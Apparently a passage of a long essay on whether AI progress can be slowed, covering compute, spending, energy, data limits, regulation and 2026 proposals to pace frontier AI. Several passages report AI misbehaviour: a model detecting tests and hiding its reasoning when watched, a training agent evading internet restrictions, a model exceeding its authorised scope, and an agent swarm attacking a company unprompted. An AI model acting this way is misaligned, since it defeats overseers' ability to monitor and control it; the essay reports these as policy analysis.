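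Ageing is much harder, because a trial that measures how long people live could take decades. Amodei hopes for a biological marker that shows early whether a treatment is slowing ageing. Such a marker could avoid most of the wait, but researchers would first have to confirm that it predicts longer life.

### The cost of building the bomb

Even when scientists know what to build, building it can be most of the work. The Manhattan Project had cost $1.9 billion by the end of 1945. About 80% of that went to the plants that produced uranium and plutonium, and 4% to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb (Wellerstein, 2013, *The price of the Manhattan Project*). Wellerstein, a historian, argues that Germany's scientists weren't far behind, but that the country was nowhere near a bomb because it never reached the stage of industrial production. Construction at the two main American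 production sites took about a year to reach its peak, according to another post on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog.

The 4% figure measures cost, so we can't use it to work out how much sooner the bomb would have been ready if its designers had thought infinitely fast. The planners could also have built less if they had known in advance which methods would succeed. The project built three kinds of uranium enrichment plant, two of which cost around half a billion dollars each, as well as heavy-water plants in case graphite didn't work in its reactors.

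### Which delays intelligence can shorten

Amodei accepts much of Kelly's argument. He lists five things that can hold back even a very intelligent AI: the speed of the physical world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, limits that people impose, and the laws of physics. He expects these limits to be severe at first and, except for the laws of physics, to weaken as AI finds ways around them. AI might, for instance, replace some animal experiments with tests on cells or help build a particle accelerator sooner.

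He predicts that AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. He thinks that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of the field's progress, and that people often make these discoveries later than they could have. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. His examples are all successes, though, so they don't show how many ideas that looked just as promising would have failed in the laboratory.

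Amodei doubts that AI could produce a century of progress in biology in one year, but he thinks a thousand years of progress in five to ten years might be possible. These views are compatible because many experiments can run at the same time. A project that needs five one-year experiments in sequence takes five years, but a thousand such projects could all finish in the same five years.

A delay slows growth only if it comes between one improvement and the next. If every drug reaches patients five years late, medical progress happens five years later but at the same rate. If researchers need the results of one five-year trial before they can design the next drug, only two generations of drugs fit into a decade. The corresponding delay in AI research is the time it takes to train and test a model, usually weeks or months, so slow drug trials are little reason to expect growth on METR's curve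 to slow.

### A century of technology in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse make a forecast for technology as a whole that resembles Amodei's. They use the growth law that economists apply to chips, g = δR^λ/A^β, with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4. Research effort has grown about 4% a year, so the law gives steady technological growth of 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year. That rate would have to rise to 12.5% to fit a century of progress into a decade.

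Making progress ten times as fast takes 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, times as much research. Ideas also get harder to find ten times as fast, so research then has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, which makes it 29 times larger over the decade. Together, these increases mean about 620 times as much research by the end of the decade. This assumes that research jumps 21.5-fold on the first day. If it grows steadily instead, it has to double every year, growing about a thousandfold in ten years.

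They then allow another factor of ten for slow experiments and scarce equipment, bringing the total increase in research effort needed to 10,000-fold. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year for a decade after AI matches human researchers. That is about ten million-fold overall, a thousand times the increase needed. They later give ten billion for what seems to be the same scenario, but that figure doesn't match their table.

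The extra factor of ten is the weakest assumption, because it requires more thinking to keep making up for a shortage of experiments. A footnote supports it with a Cobb–Douglas formula that gives thinking a weight of 0.7 and physical inputs 0.3, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. In that formula, the required increase is about 7,000-fold. But if the elasticity were 0.5 and the amount of equipment stayed fixed, unlimited thinking would raise research effort at most 3.3-fold and the pace of progress at most 2.5-fold. A century of progress would then take at least 40 years.

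MacAskill and Moorhouse also test a version in which extra researchers increasingly have to wait for experiments. Each tenfold increase in research then adds only about 2.6 percentage points to annual growth. A 10,000-fold increase raises growth from 1.5% to about 12%, short of the 15% needed. A ten-million-fold increase raises it to 19.6%, but that figure doesn't account for ideas becoming harder to find. They concede that in this version the case "no longer seems clear".

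They still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, partly because fast progress in some fields can compensate for slow progress in others. This may be true of average progress, but it doesn't help a patient if mathematics advances by a century and medicine hardly advances. Their better reason is that abundant AI researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years planning the most informative experiments. How much that would help depends on how many experiments are currently badly chosen, which nobody has measured.

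### Whether researchers can replace computers

A shortage of computing power can limit AI research, much as a shortage of laboratory equipment limits other sciences. Whitfill and Wu estimated how easily computing power and researchers can replace each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay during those years. If companies can easily substitute one for the other, they should have bought much more computing per researcher. The size of that increase, relative to the change in price, gives the elasticity of substitution, σ.

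Whitfill and Wu first measured computing as a raw amount of calculation and got σ = 2.58, which means that researchers and computers replace each other easily. But a realistic experiment needs more computing as the best models grow, so they repeated the estimate using the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its leading models. The price of such an experiment had risen faster than researchers' pay, and σ came out at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

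These answers have very different implications for a world with many machine researchers. The table shows how research effort changes if the number of researchers rises a thousandfold while computing power and the size of leading models stay fixed. The calculation weights researchers and computing equally.

| Elasticity (σ) | Where the value comes from | Growth in research effort |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | Raw computing power | 330-fold |
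| 1 | Cotra's formula | 32-fold |
| 0 | Experiments at the scale of leading models | None |

With the high value, progress can accelerate if the additional research outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas, but with a value near zero, it can accelerate only if ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider ideas getting easier to find implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then produce an intelligence explosion on their own.

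Neither estimate is reliable. They come from only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the estimate near zero badly wrong. The high estimate fell to 0.89 when they calculated computing prices differently.

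Much depends on whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. If AI researchers learn to get the same information from experiments a tenth of the size, they can run ten times as many on the same computers. Anthropic's recent acceleration is also evidence against an elasticity of zero, unless the company ran more experiments too.

### Nine years to the size of the world economy

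Companies can buy more computing power, but they can't increase their spending at the current rate for long. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that after their third-quarter results, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expected capital spending of $720–740 billion in 2026. Tom's Hardware had earlier put their plans at about $725 billion, 77% more than in 2025. Some of this spending is for other things, such as Amazon's warehouses, but AI accounts for most of the growth.

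The IMF projects world output of about $123.6 trillion in 2026, according to Voronoi's *The World's 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*. The four companies' spending of $725 billion is 0.6% of that. If their spending grew 77% every year, in nine years they would be spending as much annually as the whole world now produces in a year, because 725 × 1.77⁹ is about 123,600. The table shows how long this would take at lower growth rates, and when spending would reach a twentieth of today's world output.

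| Growth in spending per year | Years to 5% of today's world output | Years to all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 77% | 3.8 | 9 |
| 40% | 6.4 | 15 |
| 20% | 12 | 28 |

So this curve has to slow by the mid-2030s, and probably well before, even if everyone understands AI perfectly. Much faster economic growth could postpone the limit. If world output grew 30% a year, spending that rose 77% a year would take nearly 17 years to catch up with it. But such growth would require AI to have transformed most of the economy already.

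Growth in spending may soon slow. Fitzgerald expects spending of about $1 trillion in 2027, which would be growth of roughly 37%. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) cites a Bank of America estimate of up to $1.163 trillion, or growth of roughly 59%.

The companies are also running out of spare cash. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026) reports that their investment rose 93% to $496.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026, while their operating cash flow rose only 24% to $498 billion. They can borrow more, and they and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in those months. But investors are getting nervous. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost 13% of its market value in a day after its October results, although The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) also points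 to slower growth in its advertising sales.

### Chips and electricity

Companies with the money still have to wait for equipment. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Meta has committed to leasing data centres in Texas and Louisiana, but the leases don't begin until 2028 and 2029.

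Companies can grow exponentially despite such delays if they order early enough. If capacity grows 77% a year and the wait is three years, a company would have to order equipment for a business 5.5 times its present size. A company that misjudges demand by a year could end up with far too many data centres or far too few.

Electricity would soon become a problem if training compute kept growing at its old rate. Suppose that training a leading model needs one gigawatt of power, that training compute grows threefold a year, and that chips do twice as much calculation per unit of energy every two years. After ten years, a training run would need more than 1,800 gigawatts, over half of what the world's power stations now generate on average. If energy efficiency doubled every year instead, it would need about 58 gigawatts, still the output of dozens of large nuclear reactors.

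MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that humanity produces only about 0.01% as much energy as reaches Earth in sunlight, so the main difficulty is building fast enough to use more of it. They say that new power plants and high-tech factories take one to three years to build, leaving aside permits. In one of their examples, automated factories that mostly build more factories double in number about every two and a half years. That would be very fast growth for heavy industry, but it is only 16-fold in a decade, compared with 59,000-fold for computing that triples every year. They think robots could eventually speed up construction a great deal, since a robot that replaces a worker might pay for itself within six months.

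### Data that nobody has collected

AI companies can't always buy the data they need, because some of it doesn't exist yet. An AI system can generate its own data about a game by playing it, which is how DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours of training. Data about running a chip factory is much harder to generate. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, the former AI policy researcher Tom Reed considers what would happen if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work. He thinks collecting enough recordings would take months, and the first attempt to learn from them would fail.

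People are part of this limit because experts have to create or check much of the data. Peter McIntyre runs a company that builds training environments for AI developers, including some for resisting attacks on AI systems. He says only a limited number of top specialists in such attacks are available to hire.

Tom Davidson of Forethought expects AI to learn from far less data. He argues that much more efficient learning must be possible because a teenager needs only about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive. The comparison is a little unfair, since the teenager has already spent years learning how objects and people move. It does show that AI's current need for data isn't a fundamental limit, but not when someone will find a better method.

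### Which curves depend on these limits

Training compute depends most directly on money, chips and electricity, so its growth is the most likely to slow for physical reasons. Calculations per dollar can keep rising after total spending levels off, as long as chipmakers keep improving their products. Progress in medicine and robotics depends more on experiments and on data from the physical world, and could remain slow even with plenty of computing power.

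METR's time horizons and most benchmark scores depend on better algorithms as well as training compute. If training compute stopped growing but algorithms still improved threefold a year, effective compute would double about every seven and a half months instead of every three and a half. Capabilities could then keep improving exponentially at around half the old pace, if researchers could keep finding better algorithms without ever larger computers to test them on.

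## Whether societies can hold technology to a human pace

A shortage of chips or power stations slows growth whether anyone wants it to or not, but a law that makes companies wait for a safety review slows growth only while people keep it in force. The argument that people will not let technology go faster therefore rests on decisions they can reverse, unlike the argument that people cannot go faster, which rests on the limits of brains and working hours.

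Both kinds of delay can occur in a single approval. An engineer may need two days to read the test results for a new model, and may then wait three weeks for a committee to meet about her report. Better AI could shorten the reading, but only the company can remove the three-week wait.

Human limits can be cited as a reason to expect technology to slow down, but in 2026 many people cited them as a reason to slow it down deliberately. *We Should Slow Down*, a blog post from August 2026, predicts enormous technological progress in a very short time and warns that it could strain social institutions that are already fragile. It calls on developers to slow down so that people have a chance to adapt. There would be little need for this if the curves were about to flatten on their own.

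### Competition and regulation

Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that societies could not hold technology to a human pace. He thought progress would continue even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it, because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, he wrote that forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first."

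AI companies have the same problem with each other. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), the podcaster Luisa Rodriguez explains that every week a company holds back, a rival can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. All of them might prefer a general slowdown, but none wants to go first. In 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

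Kurzweil expected regulation to fail for a different reason. In a 2005 chapter reproduced in Alan's *Responses to contrarianism in AI*, he conceded that regulation could obstruct technology but said it had so far had "little measurable effect" on his trends. He compared controversies such as the one over stem cells to stones in a stream, with progress flowing around them. Later work on stem cells fit this description. The United States restricted federal funding for embryonic stem cell research in 2001, and within about six years scientists had found a way to turn ordinary skin cells into very similar cells.

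His trends are a poor test of regulation, though, because hardly any government was trying to slow them. None outlawed cheaper computing, for instance. When governments have tried to stop a technology, they have sometimes succeeded for a long time. The United States banned civil supersonic flights over land in 1973, and no supersonic airliner has been in service anywhere since Concorde retired in 2003. But Concorde burned so much fuel that few airlines wanted it. A ban is much easier to maintain when breaking it brings little advantage, so this case doesn't refute Vinge.

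His argument also assumes that somebody else can make the advance, and for AI that is most likely China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese models about seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies couldn't learn from American work. These companies train on the outputs of American models, buy training data more cheaply a few months later, and pick up ideas that others have already tested. American companies also have roughly 16 times as much computing power.

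If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy and would probably slow down too. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American computing power or automated research would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. Delaying the release of finished models might not shrink the lead at all, since Chinese companies would also have to wait for them.

These leads are still short. Suppose American companies halved their pace while Chinese companies somehow kept theirs. The gap would shrink by one month every two months, so China would catch up in 14 to 28 months. The United States could slow down alone for a year or two without falling behind, but probably not throughout the 2030s.

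### Reasons to keep people in the loop

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, and they think people should deliberately preserve some of that slowness. In their view, requiring human involvement keeps people in control of what AI does, and regulation should protect that involvement. Even without regulation, companies have some reason to keep people involved, because a badly controlled system makes expensive mistakes.

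That reason may not be strong enough. The software company that told its engineers to double their output let more changes skip human review, though no law or competitor forced it to. A rule could have required the reviews, but it couldn't have made overloaded reviewers pay attention. To keep people in control, a rule would have to limit how much work reaches each reviewer, which would slow the whole process.

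The writer Venkatesh Rao argues for slowing down on almost the opposite grounds in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026), adapting an old military saying: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI." A company whose models double in capability every four months, but which has to stop for half of every year to deal with accidents, makes no more progress than one whose models double every eight months without stopping.

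AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists the reverse argument among the objections to a slowdown, that faster work now might make progress smoother or force it to be slower later. There isn't much evidence for either, because it is hard to know how many accidents a slower company would avoid. But if Rao is right, slowing AI in the 2020s would leave it further advanced in the 2040s, so sceptics couldn't cite the slowdown as a reason to expect the curves to stay low.

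### Eighty months to make a law

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The main duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, now start in December 2027, 80 months after the proposal. Over 80 months, a time horizon would grow about 2,800-fold at METR's older doubling time of seven months, and about a million-fold at a doubling time of four months.

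Some of this delay came from a decision to give companies more time, not from how slowly lawmakers think. The duties were due to start in August 2026 until the EU postponed them by 16 months. At the faster rate, the postponement alone allows another four doublings, or 16-fold growth.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Dario Amodei writes that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to something like a country of geniuses. He accepts that governments often have good reason to be slow, because they have grave powers.

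A law doesn't need to keep up with every doubling. The European Commission wrote its proposal for the AI Act before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. Congress gave the job of approving new drugs to an agency instead of voting on each one. Setting up an agency for AI could take years, but once it existed, it could tell a company within days to wait.

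### The attempt to slow down in 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,300 people signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that called for building the option to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, identifies three claims in the letter: that AI companies are close to fully automating their research, that this would be dangerous, and that being able to slow down is a good response. OpenAI and Anthropic both posted messages of support. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

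According to Rodriguez, OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. Outside testers then found that about half the time Astra could tell it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway.

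OpenAI paused again in late September, after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported. Days later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was out by 3 December, according to *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026), in which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the new model more intelligent but in many ways less useful. Kurzweil had said in 2020 that ethical debates never held up a technology for even one week. OpenAI's pauses lasted longer than that, but they delayed it by weeks or months rather than years.

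On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the first of two essays, which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

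Amodei proposed three steps. AI companies would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, those governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when researchers could not learn much about the dangers from the weak models they had. He argues that even an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

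Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed him. President Trump rejected a slowdown within two days, saying that whoever wins with AI wins (*Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, Stanciuc, 2026). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he sees AI as a contest with China and that Congress is too divided to pass anything. China's state-run Global Times called the idea an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

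The White House got six companies to sign a voluntary AI safety accord in late September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. These measures might make AI safer, but none limits how fast a company can train its next model.

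METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving nearly twice as fast as before, so months of public support for slowing down had no visible effect on Anthropic's pace by October. But most of the year METR measured came before Amodei's essay, so the finding doesn't show that a slowdown fails when a company tries one.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

Anthropic took more concrete steps on 30 November, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The company had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that it was also moving more than a hundred employees into safety and security work. Smaller research projects continued, which Amodei admits will make up for part of the delay. He still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable",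 partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

A capability that doubles every four months completes about a third of a doubling in six weeks. If Anthropic took the same six-week break every year, and lost all the progress it would have made in that time, the doubling time would rise only to about four and a half months.

The other step, which could matter more, is a 14-day wait after Anthropic finishes a new frontier model. During that time, Anthropic will not use the model to improve later ones, except for work on safety. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer over time. Amodei wants a law that would start with a wait of 60 to 90 days and let a regulator extend it.

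Suppose each generation of AI takes four months to build the next, which is twice as capable. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle to about four and a half months, and a 90-day wait would lengthen it to seven, the same as METR's older doubling time. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited.

A fixed wait matters more as generations get faster. If every new generation has to wait 90 days, only about four fit into a year, so the doubling time can't shrink to nothing as it does in Yudkowsky's calculation. This rules out hyperbolic growth for as long as everyone obeys the rule.

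The proposed waiting periods don't rule out very fast exponential growth. Four doublings a year is 16-fold growth, twice the 8-fold growth from doubling every four months. With a 14-day wait, up to 26 generations could fit into a year, and if each were a doubling, growth would be 67 million-fold. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI therefore has a point when he calls the waiting periods "too fast" in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). He says nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

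Charlie Bullock of LawAI likes many of Amodei's proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He says the only federal bill it has supported would have overridden some state laws and kept the government from blocking dangerous models unless catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic also has new shareholders to please, since it raised $81.3 billion on the stock market eleven days before the essay appeared. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further, permanently banning superintelligent AI and pausing advanced AI development until Congress passed comprehensive rules.

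### What halving the pace would achieve

Noah Smith thinks pacing would make less difference than either side expects. In Noahpinion, he argues that if some level of AI sets off an intelligence explosion, halving the rate of progress would delay it from 2032 to about 2037, or from 2028 to about 2030. He believes that frightened governments could slow AI but not stop it completely, and that safety research would not keep up once an explosion began.

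Halving the pace doubles the remaining wait to reach any threshold, so it adds little time if the threshold is close. The table shows this for the earlier example of a time horizon that starts at 16 hours in May 2026 and doubles every four months.

| Pace | Doubling time | Horizon reaches one work-year | Growth by May 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 4 months | September 2028 | 4.4 trillion-fold |
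| Half | 8 months | January 2031 | 2.1 million-fold |
| A quarter | 16 months | September 2035 | 1,400-fold |

If the horizon grew at half the pace, it would be about two million times shorter in 2040 than at the full pace, but it would reach one work-year only 28 months later. To delay that point until the mid-2030s, people would have to cut the pace by about three quarters for nine years.

Smith may undervalue the extra time. At the recent rate of adoption, about a third of American firms would be using AI in September 2028, and about half in January 2031. That could make a real difference to how well people cope, even if the technology eventually reaches the same level. An intelligence explosion is also only one of the dangers, and a 28-month delay would help people fix security holes or prepare for job losses whether or not an explosion followed.

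### What a lasting brake would need

To enforce a limit on technology, inspectors would have to measure what it restricts. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that the 1963 test ban treaty covered nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests, which other countries couldn't reliably detect from a distance. Amodei takes the SALT agreements on nuclear missiles as a model for limiting AI self-improvement. Satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

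Amodei would rather have a regulator set capability thresholds beyond which a company couldn't train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a similar proposal within hours of Amodei's second essay. They want an adjustable limit on how far AI can surpass people, and suggest tracking progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, though OpenAI's own chief scientist admits that laboratories calculate it differently. The trouble with testing Astra supports Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, who object that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so approving models one at a time could just give companies a stamp of approval.

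Evaluators inside the companies could see more than any satellite, but Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies haven't given them the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

A cap on training compute would be a much more practical brake than a limit on self-improvement because chips and electricity are easier to count. But algorithms would keep improving, so even with training compute frozen, capabilities could keep growing at around half the old pace. At that pace, the horizon in the table would still reach one work-year in about 2031. To slow growth further, governments would have to keep lowering the cap or also restrict the computing power companies use for experiments.

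Any slowdown would also have to include China. The New Indian Express describes a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the trailing player speeds up to take advantage. In the model, this ends when the trailing player becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it gets fewer chips. A bigger prize for winning makes agreement harder, and the American president thinks the winner takes everything. But the United States and China have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could give each some reason to share the other's fears.

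People could therefore slow AI progress if they wanted to, and even a moderate slowdown would leave AI much less capable in any given year than it would otherwise be. But a slowdown that lasted through the 2030s would need a verifiable limit on computing power that both the United States and China accepted and kept tightening. As of December 2026, the United States has a voluntary accord and a few delays that companies chose themselves. Garekar thinks major laws or global cooperation are unlikely before a serious accident. An accident could change that quickly, but governments would then have to maintain the limits for years after the fear had faded, while better algorithms made the limits easier to evade.
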